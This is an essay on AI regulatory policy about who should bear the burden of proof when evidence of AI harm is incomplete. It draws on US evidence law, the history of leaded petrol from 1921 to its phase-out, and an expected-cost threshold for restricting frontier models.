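# Where the burden of proof should sit when evidence of AI harm is incomplete

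## The parts of a burden of proof

A burden of proof is a rule about who has to show what before a decision goes one way or the other, and who loses when nobody can show enough. Courts have used such rules for centuries. Lawmakers now have to write them for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where companies release new systems faster than researchers can find out what those systems do to people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may impose measures that fail or do damage, but waiting may leave people exposed.

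Suppose two countries forbid AI models that give untrained people substantial help with making biological weapons, and a company has built a new model. An outside laboratory gives a hundred volunteers who know no biology a harmless exercise that resembles one step of the work. Fourteen of the fifty who may use the model finish the exercise, compared with ten of the fifty who have only a search engine. The difference could easily be luck, but it is also consistent with the model doubling a beginner's chances. The laboratory's reviewers think it equally likely that the help is substantial or that it is not. Officials in both countries read the same results. In the first country, the regulator may stop a release only by showing that the model is more likely than not dangerous. The regulator cannot show that, so the company releases the model. In the second, the company must first show that the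 model is more likely than not safe. It cannot show that either, so it may not release the model.

Something very close to this happened in a school dispute in Maryland. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, challenged the education plan his school district had offered. The hearing judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then decided that the burden belonged to the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the US Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, as the side asking for a change. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor recounts the earlier rulings in the Court's opinion.

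### Frontier models and evaluations

An AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data, rather than following instructions written by engineers. A general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task, including writing software, answering medical questions and operating a computer. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do once they have trained it. This is why new models need to be tested.

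An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or what effects it may have. In the simplest kind, a benchmark, testers score the model's responses to a fixed set of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for inputs that get past the model's safeguards. The hundred volunteers above took part in an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have a baseline such as ordinary internet access. All of these produce evidence only about the conditions tested, so a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. Developers can assemble such results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

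### Four separate settings

O'Connor, quoting a legal textbook, calls "burden of proof" one of the "slipperiest" terms in law because it has historically covered two different things. The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence on a question. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence does not settle the question. A complete rule also needs a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be, and a default outcome, which sets what people may do while the question is open. The education statute in *Schaffer* has such a default, which lawyers call "stay-put", under which the child remains in the current placement until the dispute ends.

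The burdens of production and persuasion can fall on different parties for the same question. *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a chapter summary from an evidence-law textbook, gives the example of self-defence. In some jurisdictions the accused must first bring evidence of having acted in self-defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it. Rules for AI can also split the two burdens. The table applies four invented rules to the hundred-volunteer study.

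| Rule | Who must produce evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive | Standard of proof | Default outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator must show danger | Regulator | Regulator | More likely than not | Release | Released |
| Developer must show safety | Developer | Developer | More likely than not | No release | Held |
| Developer must test and disclose | Developer | Regulator | More likely than not | Release | Released, with the test results in the regulator's hands |
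| Developer must show safety, with early access | Developer | Developer | Clear and convincing | Release to vetted users only | Vetted users only |

"The developer must prove safety" is therefore incomplete. It suggests who must prove what, but not how strong the proof must be or whether the product may be sold in the meantime, and the missing parts can matter more. A developer who must meet only a modest standard, and may sell the product before meeting it, has a lighter burden than the phrase suggests.

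American courts usually start by placing the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to change the present state of affairs. This doesn't settle much for AI, since a company that releases a new model and a regulator that blocks one can each look like the party making the change. Agencies have sometimes moved the burden to help people who struggle to prove their case. The US Department of Labor used to apply a "true doubt" rule to coal miners claiming black lung benefits. Under that rule, as O'Connor's opinion in *Greenwich Collieries* (1994) describes it, the miner won when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because a general statute on agency procedure already put the burden of persuasion on the party seeking the order. An AI regulator could meet the same obstacle if it tried to move the burden without help from the legislature.

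### How strong is strong enough

The lowest of the usual legal standards, "substantial evidence", requires little more than some evidence. American courts uphold many agency findings that meet it. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the US Supreme Court described it as more than a "mere scintilla", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The Court also held that an expert's testimony could meet the standard even though the expert had refused to hand over the underlying data. If an AI rule used this standard, developers would probably offer summaries of private tests.

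Chief Justice Warren Burger, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), explained the three standards above that as ways of dividing the risk of error. In an ordinary dispute over money, the claim must be more likely true than not, and the two sides bear the risk of a wrong result about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so society bears nearly all of the risk. "Clear and convincing" evidence lies between these two, and courts use it where more than money is at stake, as in deportation. Courts do not usually attach numbers to these phrases, but EBSCO's reference article *Burden of proof* puts "beyond a reasonable doubt" at roughly 90 to 95% certainty. For clear and convincing evidence, 75% can serve as an illustration.

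The higher the standard of proof, the more often the outcome depends on who carries the burden of persuasion. Suppose reviewers think there is a 40% chance that a model is dangerous. If the standard is "more likely than not", the model is released whoever carries the burden, because the regulator cannot show danger and the developer can show safety at 60%. If the standard is 75%, neither side can meet it, so the model is released if the regulator carries the burden and withheld if the developer does. The same is true for every estimate of danger between 25% and 75%, and a 95% standard widens that range to between 5% and 95%. Under "more likely than not", the burden decides only exact ties, and O'Connor remarked in *Schaffer* that very few cases end in one. When the standard is high and experts are unsure about a new technology, whoever assigns the burden largely decides whether it is released.

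None of these standards requires certainty. Burger called even the reasonable-doubt standard a compromise between what can be proved and what protects the accused, since a state that had to prove guilt beyond all doubt could convict hardly anyone. The case he was deciding is closer to the AI problem than a criminal trial is. Texas wanted to confine a man to a mental hospital, partly on the ground that he would probably be dangerous, and Burger doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove this beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court required more than "more likely than not" because the man stood to lose his liberty, but less than the criminal standard because that would have blocked treatment for many people who needed it.

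A company waiting to release a product has less at stake than Frank Addington had, so his middle standard does not automatically apply to it, but the difficulty with prediction remains. If a developer had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a frontier model would never do serious harm before releasing it, the rule would amount to a ban until somebody worked out what such a proof looks like. "Proof" in this field therefore has to mean evidence adequate for the decision at hand. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also counts simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, so the evidence need not consist of injuries that have already happened.

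### Presumptions

A presumption is a conclusion that a court draws unless the other side disproves it. If someone proves that she posted a letter, the court presumes that it arrived, and the addressee must then bring evidence that it did not.

How much the addressee has to do depends on the kind of presumption. Under Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case moves only the burden of production, unless a statute provides otherwise. The burden of persuasion stays where it was. Imagine a statute that presumed every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to be dangerous. If the statute contained nothing further on the point, a developer in a federal civil case could answer the presumption by bringing evidence of safety, and the regulator would still have to persuade the court. A drafter who wants the stronger version has to write it out.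 (A presumption that nobody may rebut is simply a rule under another name.)

### The parties

The developer builds the model, usually runs the first tests, and knows what data went into training and which safety problems turned up. The regulator is the public body that can block or punish a release, but it seldom has that knowledge. It may also have no settled expert opinion to rely on. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) lists as one difficulty of regulating AI that no single body is in a position to form an expert consensus. A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or audits its developer, and it sees only what the developer allows unless the law provides for access.

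The injured person becomes involved only after something has gone wrong. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) sets out what such a person ordinarily has to prove, for instance that a product had a defect and that the defect caused the damage. Even an expert with full access to the system may find this hard to prove when nobody can trace how the system reached its output. Finally, the general public includes both the people a bad model would hurt and the people a good one would help, and most of them take no part in the proceedings.

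Many people conclude that developers should carry the burden because they know so much more than everyone else. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning behind a family of proposals. Brian Schaffer's parents made the same argument about schools. O'Connor called it their most plausible argument but rejected it, because the statute already let parents inspect the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's own. Her answer suggests that superior knowledge is a strong reason to make developers produce evidence, but a weaker reason to make them lose whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Making them lose in those cases also requires a view about which mistake is worse: a false alarm, which restricts something that is safe enough, or a missed harm, which allows something harmful. A regulator might also not know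 which records to ask for.

### Harms that strain a rule that waits for proof

A harm is uncertain when the evidence leaves open whether it will occur or how bad it will be. The usual AI example is help with making biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. A rule that waits for observed harm works badly here, because observing the harm would mean that an attack had happened. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger had a record of nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it.

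Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, draw on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. The opposing camp, which Casper and colleagues quote at length, replies that there is no past data for estimating such risks, and that governments should not commit themselves based on guesses. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, in one of the best-known statements of the evidence-first view, demand a high standard for "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues object above all to delaying rules that would produce more evidence, and one such rule, a duty to test and report, commits a government to rather little.

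Delayed harm appears years after exposure begins. Early studies suggest that relying on AI tools can weaken people's critical thinking. If that is right, a pupil who has a chatbot write most of her essays at twelve may not notice the harm until she is at work. By then the model she used will have been off the market for years, and researchers may struggle to find a comparison group of people her age who never used a chatbot. People were also exposed to leaded petrol long before its harm was proven.

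Diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people, so no single case can be traced to its cause. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly harmful statements about a group, but subtler biases survive in the ideas it associates with different people. Suppose employers screen applications with such a model, and it rejects 12 of every 100 qualified applicants from one group when an unbiased screen would reject 10. Each of the 12 has a one in six chance of having lost an interview because of bias. None of them could show that bias was more likely than not the cause, so it would be reasonable to reject each claim on its own. Yet among a million such applicants, 20,000 would have lost an interview because of bias.

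## When critics must prove harm: leaded petrol

Leaded petrol caused delayed and diffuse harm, and for half a century its makers could keep selling it unless someone else proved it was dangerous. Scientists warned against it before it went on sale. The record of what people knew at each date is unusually full, partly because the US government transcribed the main debate in 1925.

### A cure for engine knock

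A petrol engine uses fuel more efficiently if it compresses the fuel and air harder before the spark, but with the petrol of the 1920s this made the engine knock. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of petrol stopped the knock. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, puts the cost at about a penny a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, calculated in 1923 that the company could capture a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year.

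Ethyl alcohol could do the same job as tetraethyl lead if it made up 10 to 20% of the fuel, and by 1925 some two dozen other industrial countries routinely used such blends. The Ford Motor Company told one public health scientist that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of 10% blend would have cost one or two cents, before subtracting the cost of the petrol it replaced. It is less clear whether American distillers could have supplied the whole country at that price. Midgley told a meeting of chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, although company memos that Kovarik quotes show that Midgley and his colleagues had studied alcohol for years. The existence of alternatives matters for the burden of proof because how much people lose when a product is wrongly banned depends on what they would have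 used instead.

Nobody tested the additive on living things before it went on sale. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), trace the warnings through government files. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. An official there proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether the product was a risk. When the Surgeon General asked the makers in December, Midgley replied that they had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data. Sales began on 1 February 1923. General Motors later paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under a contract that came to require the company's approval before publication.

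In late October 1924, 49 men were making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Within days, five were dead and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other signs of severe poisoning. Workers had also died at two other plants, and Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths across the three. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol. The deaths showed clearly that the concentrated liquid was poisonous, but they were much weaker evidence about the danger of breathing exhaust from cars, which would burn one part of it in 1,300 parts of petrol.

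### Kehoe's rule

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought company men, doctors and trade unionists together in Washington. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) gives the speeches in full. Cumming began by explaining that no federal law allowed his service to restrict the product, even if it proved harmful. States and cities had that power, but wherever they did not use it, the product could be sold by default.

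The critics had calculations of the danger, but could not point to members of the public who had been injured. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, estimated lead exposure from measurements of carbon monoxide in New York traffic. He calculated that each litre of carbon monoxide from a car burning leaded petrol would come with up to 1.4 milligrams of lead, so a person who spent ten hours in a busy street would breathe in about half a milligram. Henderson cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter some 50,000 tons of lead a year. His colleague David Edsall warned that lead dust causes recognisable lead poisoning in only a few people, while many more develop vague ill health that doctors easily overlook.

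The companies also had a serious case. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, expected it to carry a car perhaps 50% further on each gallon. Many people at the time feared oil would run out. Howard called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said abandoning it merely out of fear would be a blunder. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, saw nothing in the health statistics of large cities that would justify a ban.

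Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired to study the hazards in its plants, said the company would stop distributing leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone could show an actual hazard in handling it or from its exhaust, or an actual danger to the public. But he insisted on facts, arguing that a product this useful should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions".

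This promise, later known as the Kehoe rule, put the burdens of production and persuasion on critics and let sales continue in the meantime. Kehoe did not say how strong the evidence had to be or who would judge it. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, adds that nobody could legally enforce the promise, so critics who thought they had met its terms had nowhere to take their evidence.

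M. DeM. Touart, a hospital doctor who had seen 39 patients with signs of tetraethyl lead poisoning, said that leaded petrol was under suspicion and should therefore stay off the market until somebody conclusively showed that it was not poisonous. Aub also wanted proof of safety first. Conclusive proof of safety would have been at least as hard to find as conclusive proof of harm, so whichever side had the burden of proof was going to lose under such a high standard.

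At the meeting, Kehoe presented his tests for lead in the urine and stools of men in Columbus, Ohio, which he chose because he believed leaded petrol had not been sold there. All ten men whose results were ready had lead in their samples. Kehoe concluded that ordinary people carry lead. Edsall thought the measurements were faulty and should be ignored. Henderson's colleague Haggard believed that leaded petrol had been sold in the city and had already contaminated everyone. Under Kehoe's rule, this disagreement was enough to keep the petrol on sale.

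The company had suspended sales on 5 May. The delegates endorsed the pause and asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, paid only from public funds, who would report by 1 January. One Pennsylvania official had argued against a pause, saying the experts could find out what leaded petrol did to people only if people were using it.

### What the government study could detect

James Leake, the Public Health Service surgeon in charge of the study, had about six months. He and his team went to Dayton and Cincinnati, where some garages and fleets had handled leaded petrol since 1923, rather than expose new people. They examined 252 men in five groups (U.S. Public Health Service, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, 1926). One of their best measures was a count of "stippled" red blood cells, which have specks that can appear when the body absorbs lead.

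| Group | Men | Share with definite stippling |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 12% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 12% |
| Garage workers handling ordinary petrol | 21 | 24% |
| Garage workers handling leaded petrol | 57 | 46% |
| Workers in two plants with lead dust | 61 | Over 90% |

The study was careful in some ways. One doctor took each man's history and assigned him a random number, and the other doctors and the laboratory staff worked from that number alone, with very few exceptions. The study included 61 plant workers to check that the examination could detect lead poisoning in men who were still well enough to work, and the doctors identified 14 cases among them.

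The experts found no clear lead poisoning in the other four groups. Drivers who used leaded petrol also had no more lead in their stools than drivers who did not. But among garage workers, stippled cells were almost twice as common in those who handled leaded petrol. The experts thought the petrol was probably responsible, although the comparison group had only 21 men, so the difference could have been due to chance.

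The typical man had been exposed for about two years, which is short for a poison that builds up in bone. Every subject was an adult man with a job, so Leake's study provided no evidence about children. Its most serious weakness was that it could detect the extra lead a man got from his own car or garage, but not the lead a whole city would get from everybody's exhaust. Leaded petrol had never made up more than 5% of sales in either city, and the drivers in the comparison group breathed the same city air as everyone else. Kovarik reports that from 1930 about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

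The seven experts reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, as long as proper regulations controlled it. They also warned that wider use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease in susceptible people. They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for the money to continue it.

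The government never did the follow-up work. Rosner and Markowitz quote Kehoe's 1928 explanation that, because the experts had found no immediate danger, the industry rather than the public should pay for further studies, under the Public Health Service's supervision. By then leaded petrol was back on sale. The company had its approval, and the condition attached to it had no date or budget, and nobody was responsible for enforcing it.

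### Forty years of research from one side

Kehoe became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation and head of a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that the industry built for him. According to Needleman, industry funded almost all American research on lead over the next half-century, and most of the money went to Kehoe. Critics who needed facts would have to get them from the company's own doctor or find another source of funding for research.

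According to Kovarik, Kehoe argued that people absorb lead naturally, that the body can cope with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. To show that absorbing lead was natural, Kehoe went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in inhabitants who had little contact with industry. To find the threshold, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years. He set the threshold for symptoms at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. Doctors used these figures to diagnose lead poisoning for decades.

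Much of this seemed reasonable, since lead does occur naturally in soil and food, people do excrete it, and many substances are harmless in small enough doses. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, and Kehoe dismissed the lead he had measured in their dishes. His threshold also applied only to the kinds of harm he looked for. A doctor checking for colic, anaemia and paralysis would not have noticed that lead had made a child slightly less attentive.

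One prediction from the 1920s was eventually tested. Reid Hunt, a Harvard pharmacologist and one of the seven experts, had tentatively estimated that traffic would put 0.02 micrograms of lead into each cubic metre of air. He relied on a company experiment in which about 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Around 1961, when leaded petrol had been on general sale for 35 years, government scientists measured the air of three cities and found at least 1.4 micrograms, seventy times his estimate. Growth in traffic may explain part of the gap.

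### Natural lead and typical lead

The first effective challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was trying to work out the age of the earth from the lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept getting into his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals to keep it out, which let him measure much smaller amounts of lead than Kehoe could. His measurements suggested that the lead levels Kehoe had taken to be natural were the result of contamination.

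In 1965 Patterson published an article distinguishing "natural" lead, the amount present before people began smelting it, from "typical" lead, the amount most people then carried. He estimated that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural level of lead. According to Needleman, Patterson's figure for the human body was about 100 times. Patterson later traced the increase over time in Greenland ice, whose layers can be dated. If he was right, finding lead in everybody was no longer reassuring, because there were no unexposed people to compare them with.

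Kehoe, who reviewed the article for the journal, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field but advised the editor to publish it so that others could see its faults. Patterson had shown that people carried far more lead than their ancestors, but he had only inferred from lead's effects at higher doses that this was making them ill.

Both men testified in 1966 before Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee on pollution. Kehoe said there was "not the slightest" evidence that traffic policemen, garage attendants or ordinary motorists were taking in more lead than in 1937. When Muskie asked whether other doctors agreed that lead was harmless below the level of poisoning, Kehoe conceded that few would be as certain as he was, then cited his own experience. He also said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen. Patterson replied with figures from a separate national monitoring network, which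 had recorded a rise there. Needleman notes that Kehoe's team had taken fewer of its later samples near factories, which might account for the fall.

Patterson told the senators that city dwellers had 0.17 parts per million of lead in their blood, against 0.11 for people outside cities, and that food could not explain the difference. He also rejected the idea of a threshold below which lead is harmless. He argued that people respond to a poison by degrees, and that the classic symptoms are only the far end of the range. William Stewart, the Surgeon General, had already told the subcommittee that lower exposures might do subtle but serious harm, especially to children and pregnant women, but the research that could settle the question had hardly begun.

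### What "will endanger" requires

In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Three years later the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages, to an average of 0.5 grams a gallon by 1979. It had no single study that tied exhaust lead to illness, so it relied on several weaker lines of evidence: many city children had worrying amounts of lead in their blood, people absorb lead from the air they breathe, and small children swallow dust containing lead from exhaust.

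The Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers sued, and in 1975 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, struck down the rule by two votes to one. Judge Malcolm Wilkey wrote that the agency had misread the statute and that its evidence would have been too weak in any case. *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, objected that the decision demanded "a high quantum of proof" and would greatly impede public health regulation. The full court reheard the case under the same statute and on the same evidence, and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented on the panel, wrote the majority opinion.

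Wright held that to endanger people is to threaten them with harm, so the agency could act before any harm happened, but it had to find a significant risk. It could weigh the likelihood of harm against its severity, so a small chance of grave harm could count as a danger, and so could a large chance of milder harm. Where the science was uncertain, the agency could rely on links that it suspected but could not fully prove. It could not act on a hunch, and judges would still check that its reasoning made sense.

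The decision left the burden of proof with the EPA, which still had to produce evidence and justify its rule, but now had to show a significant risk instead of an injury. For a harm this slow and thinly spread, that change may matter more than who carries the burden. Henderson's 1925 arithmetic could never have proved actual injuries, but an official might infer a risk from evidence of that sort.

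Wilkey, now in dissent, wrote for himself and two colleagues, and a fourth judge dissented separately. Wilkey thought the majority had demanded too little proof from the agency. Because people also get lead from paint, food and water, he said the EPA had to show that the lead from cars would do significant harm of its own, and that it had offered mostly speculation. His reading of the statute was plausible, since Congress had written "will endanger", not "might". The following year Congress changed the phrase to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public, which settled the point in Wright's favour.

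Hardly anyone involved seems to have known that the same controversy had arisen in 1925. Kovarik reports that none of the lawyers had heard of it, and Wright's opinion treats the danger as a recent discovery.

### Teeth, blood and catalytic converters

The best evidence of harm to children came after the ruling. In 1979 Herbert Needleman, the paediatrician who later wrote the history cited above, published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of children in two towns near Boston, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. His team collected their milk teeth because teeth store lead for years, whereas blood mainly shows recent exposure. After adjusting for differences such as the parents' education and the mother's own test score, the researchers found that the 58 children with high lead levels had an average IQ of about 102, compared with about 107 for the 100 children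 with low levels. Teachers also rated more than 2,000 pupils without knowing their lead levels, and the more lead a child's teeth contained, the more often the teacher described the child as distractible or disorganised.

A study like this cannot fully exclude other causes, because poorer homes tend to have both more lead and more of the other things that lower test scores. Critics attacked the statistics for years and accused Needleman of misconduct. Investigators found errors but no misconduct, and other teams found similar effects elsewhere. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from infancy. IQ fell by about seven points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre. More than half of that loss came below 10, well under Kehoe's threshold of 60 for children.

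Meanwhile the amount of lead in American petrol was falling, for a reason that had little to do with this research. Car makers had begun fitting catalytic converters to meet new limits on smog, and lead ruins the catalyst. From 1974 the EPA required larger filling stations to stock unleaded petrol so that the new cars could use it. Much of the decline would therefore have happened even if Wilkey had won.

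The reduction in petrol lead was also a large natural experiment. Between 1976 and 1980 a national health survey took blood from nearly 10,000 people. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average blood lead level had dropped 37% over the survey, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, while the lead used in petrol fell by roughly half. Lead in food and paint was also declining, so petrol may not explain the whole drop. But Kehoe had taught that people took in about twenty times as much lead from food and drink as from the air. If exhaust mattered that little, such a large drop would be hard to explain. By 1988–91 the average was below 3 micrograms per decilitre.

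These data helped to defeat a proposal in the early 1980s to loosen the limits on lead. In 1985 the EPA cut the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1, and published a cost-benefit analysis of the change. It estimated that in 1986 the change would add about $608 million to refining costs and bring $7.8 billion in benefits. About $5.9 billion of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, but the evidence for that effect was new and the agency did not base its decision on it. Without the blood pressure benefits, the total was still three times the cost. Drivers' estimated savings on car maintenance, $914 million, were alone more than the added cost of refining.

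The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after Midgley's discovery. Many small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

Estimates of the total damage depend heavily on their assumptions, but they are so large that leaded petrol would be one of the worst mistakes in the history of public health even if the true damage were a fifth as great. Michael McFarland and colleagues calculated in 2022 that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 each. No national blood survey exists from before 1976, so for older people they inferred childhood blood lead from the amount of lead in petrol at the time, then converted it into IQ with a curve from later studies. Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield estimated in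 2011 that ending leaded petrol was preventing about 1.2 million early deaths a year and was worth $2.4 trillion annually. They extended mostly American findings to the rest of the world and included the benefits of lower crime, though researchers still dispute the link between lead and crime.

### What another rule would have changed

If the companies had been required to prove leaded petrol safe under the ordinary standard of "more likely than not", a regulator would quite possibly have let them sell it. By early 1926 they could have pointed to 134 men who had driven on leaded petrol or handled it, typically for about two years, without a clear case of lead poisoning among them, and to seven eminent experts who saw no reason for a ban. Touart's demand for conclusive proof would have kept leaded petrol off the market, but few new chemicals could have passed that test.

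A rule requiring new evidence as use grew after 1926 might have done more. The experts had said they could not judge the effects of much wider use. If permission had lapsed once leaded petrol reached, say, a fifth of sales, the makers would have had to produce new evidence at that level of exposure, and independent scientists might have been measuring lead in city air and in city children's blood in the 1930s. An AI developer that tests a model on a few hundred volunteers and then releases it to hundreds of millions of people leaves a similar gap in the evidence. The Pennsylvania official was right that some effects appear only in use, which is a reason to expand use in steps and keep checking for those effects. The burden of production can continue after the first sale.

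Leaded petrol is also a single case, and people retell it because it ended so badly. People don't usually write histories of additives that worried a few professors in the 1920s and then did no harm. The case shows that a rule of waiting for proof can miss an enormous harm for fifty years, but a legislator cannot learn from it how often that happens, or how many useful products a stricter rule would have kept from people who needed them.

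## Estimate the cost of each kind of mistake

Leaded petrol shows how large a missed harm can become. But restricting a safe and useful product also hurts people, and no rule can avoid both mistakes when the evidence is incomplete. A legislator has to compare the harm from each mistake to choose a standard of proof.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the chance that a product is seriously harmful, H the loss from a missed harm and C the loss from a false alarm. If a regulator allows the product, the expected loss is p × H, because people lose H only if the product turns out to be harmful. If the regulator restricts it, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C, because the restriction is a mistake only if the product is safe. Restricting is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

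p > C ÷ (C + H)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability of harm, which matches the "more likely than not" standard in ordinary civil cases. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Criminal courts treat convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is about 91%.

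The philosopher Huw Price reaches the same conclusion without algebra in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), where he argues that the burden of proof should be unequal when one mistake is worse than the other. He borrows an example from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Hospital emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending home someone who is having one is much worse.

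A legislator can write the same threshold into law in two ways. If the threshold is a 10% chance of danger, the law could require the regulator to show at least that chance, or require the developer to show safety with 90% confidence. On the same evidence, both rules block the same releases. They may still differ in practice, because the side that loses when the evidence is inconclusive has more reason to look for more. Judge Wright's majority in the 1976 leaded petrol case took the first approach when it let the EPA act on a small chance of grave harm.

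Scientists set their own threshold to keep false alarms out of the journals, so they usually avoid announcing an effect that luck could easily have produced. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, finds that preference appropriate in pure science, where nobody's welfare depends on the answer, but treats research that affects people's welfare as a separate case. The hundred-volunteer study of help with biological weapons would not have met a journal's standard for showing that the model was dangerous. But the study's reviewers thought danger and safety equally likely, and at 50% the threshold rule calls for restriction whenever a missed harm would be worse than a false alarm.

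### A cheap measure and a costly one

Suppose a new AI model might help criminals do $10 billion of damage. Blocking its release would prevent the damage, but if the model is safe, people would lose $4 billion in benefits. Requiring the developer to report safety tests to the regulator would cost only $2 million. If there is a one-in-ten chance that someone reading the report spots the danger in time to prevent the damage, the requirement would prevent an average of $1 billion in damage when the model is dangerous. The table uses these invented figures, except in the last row, where the damage could be ten times larger.

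| Measure | Loss if the model is safe (C) | Loss prevented if it is dangerous (H) | Restrict if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report test results | $2 million | $1 billion | 0.2% |
| Block the release | $4 billion | $10 billion | 29% |
| Block the release, larger possible damage | $4 billion | $100 billion | 4% |

An official who puts the chance of danger at 5% should require the report and, if the possible damage is $10 billion, let the company release the model. Any estimate between 0.2% and 29% leads to the same decisions. If the damage could reach $100 billion, an official with the same 5% estimate should block the release.

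H includes only the harm that the measure would prevent. If criminals can already get the same help from another model, blocking this one prevents little harm, so the threshold rises.

### The sum in 1925

The delegates who met in Washington in 1925 could have made a rough version of this calculation. On the figures then available, switching from leaded gasoline to a 10% alcohol blend would have cost drivers at most about a cent a gallon. In a hypothetical city of a million people that burned 100 million gallons a year, a ban on leaded gasoline would have cost drivers up to $1 million a year. If an official saw a 10% chance that the exhaust would make residents ill, the ban made sense if the illness would cost the city more than $9 million a year. If one resident in fifty fell ill, that threshold would equal $450 per sick person for a year of poor health, or a few months' wages.

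The companies could have answered that there was not enough alcohol. Suppose they were right, petrol cost 20 cents a gallon, and the additive would carry a car 50% further, as Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation expected. Without the additive, the city would have needed another 50 million gallons, at $10 million a year. The illness would then have had to cost more than $90 million to justify a ban. Midgley's assertion that no other material was available therefore mattered a great deal, because if it was true, it raised this threshold about tenfold.

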